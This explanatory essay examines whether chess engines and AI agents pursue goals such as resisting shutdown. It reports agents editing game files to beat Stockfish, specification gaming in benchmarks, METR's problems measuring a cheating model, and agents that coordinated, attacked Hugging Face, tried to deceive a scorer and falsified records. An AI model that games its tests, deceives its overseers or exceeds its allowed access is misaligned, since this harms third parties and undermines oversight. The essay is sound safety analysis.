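That answer is consistent with most of Omohundro's argument, because his definition of an intelligent system already includes acting in the world, and he was writing about "sufficiently advanced" systems. But he invited the misunderstanding by saying in his talk that the argument covered nearly every system at the conference once it became powerful enough. He expected self-improvement to turn programs that don't act in the world into ones that do, but he didn't explain how a program that can only compare chess positions would begin that process.

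The objection also holds only if somebody has defined the search space, as was true of every chess program in 2008. But when a user asks in plain English for a language model that can run commands on a computer to win a game, nobody has specified whether "win" refers only to legal moves. Experiments such as *CheatBench* (2026), in which agents playing chess and Go can edit the game's files, test how models interpret such a request.

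### Goals that agree on the board

The LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals* gives a better version of the objection, because it relies on how programs learn rather than on a definition. The post accepts that "trying to win" explains a chess program's moves well, but points out that the program does little else to win. It doesn't protest when the opponent makes an illegal move or look for more games to win.

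Some of these programs now bait weaker opponents, though the author says they don't. Leela's odds versions set traps for people, which they learned to do by playing against imitations of people. This supports the author's larger point that a program learns what its training rewards.

The author argues that many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and that only a few of them would look like trying to win in the outside world. Two invented scoring rules for a chess robot illustrate this. A one-game rule gives the robot a point for winning the current game, while a career rule gives it a point for every game it ever wins. The operator plans to unplug the robot after the current game. If the robot blocks the socket, it can play another 1,000 games and win 70% of them.

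| Choice | Value under the one-game rule | Value under the career rule |
|---|---|---|
| Play a move that wins 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Play a move that wins 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Let the operator pull the plug after the game | adds 0 | adds 0 |
| Block the socket after the game | adds 0 | adds 700 |

As long as the choice of move doesn't affect whether later games take place, both rules pick the same move in every position. Someone who studied a million of the robot's games could not tell which rule it followed. Training on those games can't separate the rules either, because it corrects a program only when the program plays or evaluates a position badly, and the rules differ only at the socket, which is never part of a game.

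A third rule could give a bonus for letting the operator shut the program down quickly, and it too would choose identical moves. So chess training favours neither a safe goal nor a dangerous one. This hardly matters for an ordinary engine, which probably contains none of these rules. The author notes that any part of the network that dealt with the outside world wouldn't help it play chess, so training doesn't favour developing one.

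It is less clear what happens when the system already knows about the world. Training doesn't pick a goal at random from all the possible ones, so the scarcity of dangerous goals doesn't by itself show that they are unlikely. A language model has already learned about winning, rules and operators from human writing, and a general tendency to win might be easier for it to learn than one limited to the chessboard.

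### What MIRI meant by the example

The post criticised *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Problem* presents Stockfish as an existing system with goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world to produce a specific long-term outcome. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish play less strongly, and if one plan fails it immediately finds another. MIRI argues that AI systems will need the same persistence to complete long tasks in an unpredictable world, and that a persistent system with the wrong goal would treat people who try to stop it as obstacles.

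A MIRI staff member who had worked on the document replied to the post that they had never heard anyone claim that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous. They recalled that the Stockfish example was meant to answer two common objections, that AI will never outdo humans at mental work and that it will never pursue a goal reliably over a long period. AI systems can do both in chess, which is enough to refute the two objections and makes it plausible that they could eventually do both in much more complicated settings.

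The post's author answered that no reasonable person holds those objections. The staff member insisted that members of the public raise them very often.

The example works as a refutation of "never". It provides much less support for the next part of MIRI's case, in which the persistent system turns against people who want to switch it off. Stockfish persists through long games but does nothing to prevent being switched off, so a system can persist at a task without resisting shutdown. MIRI therefore needs its separate argument that a system good enough at long real-world tasks would have to deal with every kind of obstacle, including human ones. That could be true, but Stockfish isn't evidence for it.

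### Few outputs or narrow training?

The staff member and the author agreed that chess programs are safe but disagreed about why. The staff member thought it was because a chess program's action space, the set of all actions it can take, is small enough for someone to list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous. A chess move names a starting square and a destination, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, ignoring the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. A language model that chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10^470 different texts of 100 fragments, which is far too many to check one by one.

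However, the number of outputs a system has is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A machine with only two outputs is dangerous if one of them launches a missile. Even a chess program could send a message by choosing between two equally good moves on each turn, and 40 turns would be enough to spell a five-letter word at eight bits per letter. Stockfish's outputs are safe because they have no important effects outside the game.

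The author replied that narrow training matters more than the number of possible outputs. A language model trained to play chess very well could still write anything, but the author expects that it would not acquire a desire to win, or even a preference for chess, because the training would reward only good moves.

Suppose engineers connect Stockfish to a robot arm that can reach the power switch. Stockfish still sends the arm only chess squares, so the wider range of possible movements doesn't change what it tries to do. This suggests that training affects what a system tends to do. But a broadly trained system, however dangerous its goal, could do little harm if it could only name squares and nobody read messages into them. A system's action space therefore limits how much damage its tendencies can cause.

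The author also claimed that all AI training is narrow to some extent, because nobody can build a training environment as complex as the world. The staff member answered that companies already buy and sell virtual environments for training AI systems, and that nobody knows how realistic these must be. Another commenter mentioned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had learned to get users' approval by flattering them, though no designer had listed flattery as a legal move. This is consistent with the author's principle, since training had rewarded approval, but it undermines the comfort the author draws from it, because people become part of the game when their reactions are part of the reward.

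Their disagreement bears on which systems people can safely build. The author suggested that a powerful theorem-proving program might stay narrow and still help researchers work out how to make general systems safe. The staff member guessed that the vast majority of such programs would be safe even under heavy optimisation, but said the details of how they were built would matter a great deal.

### When the argument applies

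Omohundro's argument applies to a system only if several conditions are all met. Engineers can check some by inspection and the rest by experiment.

| Condition | Stockfish | How to check another system |
|---|---|---|
| It takes account of things beyond its task, such as an operator's plans | No | Announce a shutdown and see whether its choices change |
| It can affect those things | Hardly at all | List the files, accounts, machines and people it can reach |
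| It favours outcomes beyond the present task | No | Vary whether a shutdown would prevent future work |
| Resisting is worth the cost by its own standards | Does not arise | Make resistance harder or less useful and see whether it becomes rarer |

Suppose an AI agent has to play ten games of chess on a computer whose shutdown schedule it can edit. In half the trials, the computer is scheduled to shut down after the fifth game, and in the other half after the tenth. If the agent postpones the shutdown in 30 of 100 trials when games remain and in two of 100 when none do, it is probably trying to keep its chess from being interrupted, as Omohundro predicted. If it postpones the shutdown equally often in both cases, the cause is more likely to be a habit of tidying up settings, or a wish to stay on that has nothing to do with chess.

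The instructions need the same care, because an agent told to finish all ten games whatever happens may treat this as permission to change the schedule. The experimenters should add trials in which the operator clearly says that the shutdown takes priority. In those trials, a system like the one Russell proposes would leave the schedule alone, while Omohundro's robot would still change it.

An agent that never edits the schedule may have no such drive, or may not have realised that it could. The experimenters can rule out the second explanation by asking it to make the edit in a few trials. It is harder to rule out that the agent behaved well because it recognised the experiment.

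## AI systems that change the game instead of playing it

Stockfish could never edit a shutdown schedule, because it can only output a move. A separate program checks that the move is legal, updates the board and records the result.

Developers often have a language model play chess as an agent, which types commands on a computer, reads the output and types more commands. To move a knight, the agent runs a command that passes the move to the game program. But the same computer may also hold the file that stores the position, the program that plays the other side and the program that decides who has won. If the agent has permission to change these files, it can also move the knight by editing the stored position, although the rules of chess forbid this.

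Such an agent's action space includes much of the game's setting, so the search-space objection to Omohundro's chess robot doesn't apply to it.

### Chess with access to the files

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several language models this kind of access. According to Fortune (2025), each model played Black against Stockfish and entered its moves through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The prompt included the sentence "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine". The models could write notes before each move, which let the researchers follow some of their reasoning.

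Without any suggestion from the researchers, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek R1 11% of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tried to cheat only after the researchers suggested it, the news site The Decoder reports.

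In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then gave itself a dominant position by editing the file that stored the board, and Stockfish resigned. In other games it tried to replace Stockfish with a dummy program, or to start its own copy of Stockfish and get moves from it.

The tampering usually failed. According to the technology site BGR, o1-preview lost all 71 games in which it didn't cheat and won seven of the 52 in which it did. That is a success rate of 13%, but with so few games the true rate could be from about 7% to 25%. R1 never won a game by cheating. By BGR's counts, o1-preview cheated in 42% of 123 games rather than 37%, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

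Even a 13% chance of winning was far better than o1-preview could expect from legal play against Stockfish. An agent optimizing only for the recorded result would have tampered every time. o1-preview did so in fewer than half of its games, so either it often failed to identify tampering as an option or something in its training kept it from tampering.

### What the prompt allowed

One objection is that the researchers asked o1-preview for a win rather than a fair game. They think the word "powerful" in the prompt may have been enough to make it start manipulating files. A person given this task and a command line might take it for a hacking puzzle.

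Some press coverage also overstated the result. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* rejects the idea that the models became conscious. It adds that Time magazine published its article before the study came out, and that critics questioned the conclusions almost at once. Bondarenko and his colleagues had claimed only that reasoning models often hack the test by default and may resort to hacking when a problem is difficult.

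o1-preview's note is evidence that it wasn't confused about the rules, because it contrasts winning with winning fairly. But a model that honestly believed its user wanted a win by any means could have written the same note. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the games with an added instruction to play only legal moves.

That instruction would still allow an agent to ask its own copy of Stockfish for advice, since the agent would play only legal moves and leave the position file alone. A tournament arbiter would disqualify it, but a newspaper that wanted the best move for its chess column would be happy with the result. Whether this is cheating depends on what the user wanted, which the rules of chess don't cover.

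### Eight tests away from the chessboard

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regarded the chess experiment as a toy example and built eight tests of specification gaming, most based on office work or programming.

| Test | How a model can score well without doing what people want |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Give friendly customers the link for rating the model, but leave it out for hostile ones |
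| Data entry | Invent an answer to a task whose instructions are missing |
| Email assistant | Tell the user to ignore an email that recommends a better assistant |
| Sales | Reach a quota by recording invalid sales |
| Programming, easy problems | Write code that passes every test, including one that demands a wrong answer |
| Programming, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Pick a wrong answer after learning that the grader will reward it |
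| Multiple choice between actions | Pick a bad action that earns a high reward |

A model might leave out the rating link by accident, so the researchers compare how often it does so with hostile and friendly customers. If it omits the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate of specification gaming is 20%. They do the same for the email test, where the comparison is an email about an unrelated product.

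In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article but found that the file was empty. Without needing to break into anything, it read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary.

Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the tests. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones, but the differences show that capable models don't inevitably game a flawed test.

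In several of the tests, as in the task of beating Stockfish, honest work can't fully succeed. The valid sales can't reach the quota, no correct program passes the faulty test, and nobody can do a task without its instructions. An honest model has to accept a lower score or report the problem. The rates therefore describe how models behave in these situations, and they may be much lower when honest work can fully succeed.

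### What makes the behaviour more common

Bondarenko's results suggested that training a model to reason might make it more likely to cheat, but o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer to a math problem or code that passes its tests.

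The further training increased specification gaming in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A model that gamed 10% of its tasks before training would game 13.2% after the smallest increase and 27% after the largest. OLMo 3, whose starting version had already learned from reasoning written by other models, had the smallest increase. DeepSeek V3 and R1 had the next smallest, at 56%.

On average, the increase was 301% in the coding tests and 43% in the others. This fits the idea that models learn the habit from training, which includes many programming tasks. A less worrying part of the explanation is that some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tests to cheat, so training may have made them more competent without making them more willing to cheat.

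The researchers can't tell how much of the effect comes from cheating that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning about how to get a high score. If it is mostly rewarded cheating, better scorers in training would prevent it. If the reasoning alone can produce the effect, better scorers would help less.

Longer reasoning had a small effect. All six models gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also behaved better with more reasoning on at least one test. The two Claude models' rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. Some of their cheating may therefore be a reflex that brief reasoning corrects, while other models seem more likely to reason their way into cheating.

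### Telling a model not to

Instructions reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't complete, invented answers in the data-entry test fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still produced them 7% of the time. A similar option to opt out worked less well in the programming tests.

The researchers also tried forbidding the trick that each test made possible. This reduced specification gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the tests anyway. In the sales test the rate fell almost to zero, so models had probably treated the invalid sales as acceptable until somebody ruled them out. The ban made much less difference in the programming tests.

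Whoever writes such a ban must already know the trick. The researchers knew the tricks because they had built the tests, but they expect bans to work less well in real use, where nobody knows all the possible tricks. Unlike the rules of chess, a ban in an office or on a computer network covers only what somebody has foreseen.

Developers could instead put the scorer where the agent can't reach it, which would make the agent more like Stockfish. This is sensible for a test, but in ordinary work an agent needs access to the things it is supposed to change. A programming assistant needs to edit files, for example, and some of those files may contain the tests that check its work.

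### One model, three scores

When an agent can win by tampering, evaluators have to decide what counts as a win before they can measure its skill. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

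| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the attempt had not taken place | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

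The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent faces ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers drop the five tasks it cheated on, the rate is three out of the remaining five, or 60%.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for a user who wants honest work. But this may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Dropping the tasks where a model cheated assumes that they are about as hard as the rest, but a model probably cheats most where honest work is hardest. For Sol, dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success may measure skill at finding flaws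 in the tests more than skill at software. All three methods depend on METR detecting the cheating, since it would record any cheating it missed as an honest success.

A chess rating avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the legal moves and the game program enforces them. METR had to decide for itself what was allowed, and it believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It relied partly on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

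METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI's own monitoring had caught other misbehaviour. It therefore thought OpenAI would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Within weeks, Sol took part in a much more serious incident. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but many found a way to communicate, and some of those attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

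OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of Sol.

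ExploitGym reports that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The agents soon found a way to produce the proof without using the flaw, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

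OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have submitted the proof and passed. Instead, 700 agents misunderstood the rules and attacked a company to get round a rule that nobody was enforcing.

Criticism of the prompt is less convincing here than in the chess experiment. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

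Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, so a wish for a high score doesn't fully explain their behavior. The investigators found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher said that some of their training had involved working with other agents.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though every case they saw was a small and obvious test. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were instead thinking about the automatic scorer.

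The investigators had to rely on Sol to read most of the material, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events before 14 July, so it didn't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Christiano's reading

Paul Christiano discussed the incident in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto. He was by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but acknowledged that no quantitative model could estimate it.

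The interviewer Rob Wiblin summarises Christiano's view of the incident in his introduction to the lectures they published. In this view, the incident followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted takeover would. It lacked two escalations, as the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

The resemblance is real, because agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other, divided up the work, gained access to other people's computers and tampered with records. Carlsmith had listed coordination between AI agents as one route to a decisive advantage, and more than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, but agents in the new tests had set up others by the evening of 8 July.

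Some of the agents' behaviour also supports Christiano's account of what was missing. Most of them stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of those locked out guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered, apparently without considering that people might have cut off its access.

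Christiano expects later systems to be different. He warned, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and would then look for ways to overcome it. The incident is a plausible starting point for this concern, because the agents spent days looking for ways around everything else that seemed to block a passing score.

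However, almost any large unauthorised project would need communication, shared work and access to more computers, so agents that only want to fool a scorer will take many of the same steps as agents that want to seize power. The incident is strong evidence that agents are able and willing to take those steps, but much weaker evidence that they will acquire aims such as seizing power. Christiano seems to accept the difference in scale. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he described the harms so far as "very small-scale" and said that they might become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks.

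### Faults in the test and the training

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Many security specialists blame the company more than the models and mostly see a failure to take basic precautions, according to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay agrees that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but adds that more capable agents will need better methods.

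The test seems almost designed to produce trouble. The agents had instructions to hack, many had impossible tasks, some ran for days, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would normally block such work. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares tests of this kind to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe.

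The missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why hundreds of them chose to attack a company they knew was outside their task. The test also damaged someone else's property, whereas car makers run crash tests on closed tracks.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the agents were in a sense doing what OpenAI had told them to do, but argues that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible follows that instruction by turning the whole world into paperclips. The reply is fair, since a system that breaks into another company to pass a test has a serious fault, whoever wrote the test. But the paperclip machine destroys everyone, and Christiano's two missing escalations account for much of the difference between that story and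 what happened in July.

An AI system's aims come from its training, so faulty training can itself be the cause of dangerous aims. OpenAI reported another case on 18 November. After losing its record of earlier work, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If so, an attempt to make the model safer produced a new kind of misbehaviour.

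### Evidence that would separate the readings

The practical disagreement is about how agents like these will behave after developers repair the tests. If poor test design was the main cause, they should behave well once every task is solvable, the instructions clearly forbid using outside systems and the usual safeguards are on. If Christiano is right, they should misbehave in other ways whenever a high score is hard to get honestly. OpenAI could check this by running the same model on the original and repaired tests, on computers with no connection to the outside world, and changing one condition at a time.

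Tracing the cause of the misbehaviour would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Suppose developers found and repaired the training tasks that had rewarded cheating, then retrained the model. If cheating then became rare even in unfamiliar kinds of work, the training fault would have been limited. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't try this because they had no access to the companies' training tasks.

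Neither experiment directly addresses the two missing escalations. To test for those, researchers could tell agents that an engineer will review their work and stop any agent found cheating, then look for plans to mislead, delay or get around the engineer. If agents that go to great lengths to fool an automatic scorer leave the engineer alone, the step that worries Christiano is large. If they treat the engineer as another part of the scoring system, the step is much smaller than it appears from the July records.

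A good result would still be hard to interpret. In the eight tests, models occasionally wrote that they might be in an evaluation, and they may often have suspected it without writing it down. METR adds that outsiders can't rule out hidden misbehaviour by testing a model before release. They would need access to the developer's internal systems, including records of what each round of training rewarded.

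## Several developers, shared losses and rules that can be renegotiated

OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but other companies were building similar systems, and each had reason to fear falling behind. Chess is a zero-sum game with only two sides, whereas AI development involves many companies and states, and a bad enough accident at one of them could harm them all. Unlike chess players, these companies and states can also agree on new rules or change what winning is worth while the contest is going on.

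### A chess set with two white sides

Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex discussed the comparison of a robot takeover to a game of chess in his essay *A metaphor* (2000). He wrote that the analogy has two things to commend it: "it is simple, and it is wrong." He objected to the idea of two clear sides and one final result, after which the winners carry on with their lives.

As an alternative, Whitby imagined a game in which "Yoko decides that white was the best choice after all". This seems to refer to the artist Yoko Ono, who made a chess set in 1966 with white pieces on both sides of a white board, so that players soon lose track of whose pieces are whose. Whitby used the set to represent people and machines developing together, and asked who would be playing whom and where the takeover would be.

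Suppose two companies use AI agents to write software, and each company's staff and agents work together to compete with the other company. If the agents at both companies started hiding mistakes from their supervisors, both companies' supervisors would share a problem. Unlike chess pieces, the people and agents could not be divided into two sides that stayed the same on every issue.

A takeover is possible even when the sides are unclear, because some machines could have aims that conflict with everyone's without anyone knowing which machines they are. Whitby's argument that a takeover isn't inevitable also relies on other differences between chess and the real world. For example, the real world isn't closed and has no prescribed moves. He advised people not to connect machines to the world without good reason, and not to give them a wish to start playing.

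### Three games with the same two moves

Rivals facing a possible shared disaster have something to bargain over, because both want to avoid it. The risk also makes each side's best choice depend on what the other will do. A company deciding how fast to develop AI therefore has to consider its rivals' intentions, which a perfect chess player could ignore.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down, without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, 4 is a company's best result and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

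In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst result is to slow down while the rival races.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

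Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but the worst result is that neither swerves.

| Chicken | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here A should do the opposite of B, so there are two equilibria in which one company races and the other slows down. (There is also a third, in which each chooses at random.) If A doesn't know what B will do, it should race only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow down. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, that threshold rises to more than 99%.

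In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag Hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should now do the same as B. Both slowing down is one equilibrium, and both racing is another. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Neither company wants to race if the other is slowing down, so they need only a good reason to trust each other.

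### Choosing the table

The payoff table that fits best depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a company that leads alone gets 10, its rival gets 2, and each gets 6 if they finish level. Both get 0 in a disaster, which can't happen if both slow down.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Racing or slowing against a slow rival | Racing or slowing against a racing rival | Resulting game |
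|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 9 or 6 | 4.8 or 1.8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10% | 80% | 9 or 6 | 1.2 or 1.8 | Chicken |
| 50% | 60% | 5 or 6 | 2.4 or 1 | Stag Hunt |
| 50% | 95% | 5 or 6 | 0.3 or 1 | Slowing down is always better |

Two companies with the same ambitions can therefore disagree about which game they are in because they disagree about the risk.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion commentary from September 2026, Kluth chooses between the first two games. He starts with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1953 compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Writers often paired that image with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kluth thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma may be too optimistic a model for AI, because players who meet repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did through deterrence.

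The tables show how repetition helps. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. A company that races first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing on average by doing this if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But if one side might soon win for good, or a disaster might end the contest, that chance falls and the arrangement can collapse.

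Kluth prefers Chicken, which he illustrates with an image from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Schelling imagined two enemies with matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since both would burn, but either can make an accidental fire more likely. Kluth adds that AI agents are like matches that spark by themselves.

The gasoline room represents accidents well. Chicken differs from an AI race because a driver who swerves survives, whereas a company that slows down could still suffer from a disaster that its rival causes. If one racing company is as dangerous as two, a company that slows down while its rival races loses its lead without reducing the risk. Chicken is the right model only if one company's restraint substantially lowers the total risk.

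Kluth hopes the United States and China can turn the contest into a Stag Hunt, with AI's benefits as the stag. He also thinks all these games no longer apply once AI systems become players, because those systems may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the reasoning that leads to the Prisoner's Dilemma. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The paper argues that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and may overestimate the winner's gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This last argument challenges the assumption in the tables that the two sides choose independently. If B races only because it sees A racing, A is choosing between both racing and both slowing down.

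### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, each choosing how much safety to give up, whereas two-by-two tables allow only two players and two speeds.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than lowering safety does.

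Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The team values winning over a rival's win by s × e, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so the safety level is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

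The paper repeats the analysis for teams that know only their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-ranked team.

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Risk of disaster | Where the formula applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | µ below en |
| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ below en − e + 1 |
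| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ below e |

For larger values of µ, the risk is zero when teams know nothing. It is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) when they know only their own capability, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) when they know everyone's. These formulas give the following risks.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
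|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

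Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each team then has to consider that it may already be ahead, in which case cutting safety would only make its own victory more dangerous. If a team knows it is weak, it has more reason to cut safety, because it can hardly win without taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake it. The second team would then value its own victory at less than 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the lead were only 0.03, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.06.

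This doesn't mean secrecy is good policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing already promotes secrecy, which weakens public debate about the risks. Rivals that want to slow down together also need to know whether the others are doing so. The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't make agreements, so the model leaves out this major use of information.

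### Assumptions in the race models

A reader in the forum discussion *ai arms race* questioned whether a team gains speed by abandoning safety. An AI system has to work in the real world to be useful, so its developers have some reason to make it safe anyway. For example, a company can't sell a programming agent that often deletes its customers' files. This objection applies to faults that customers notice early, but not to those that appear only after the system has become powerful. Someone in the discussion also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

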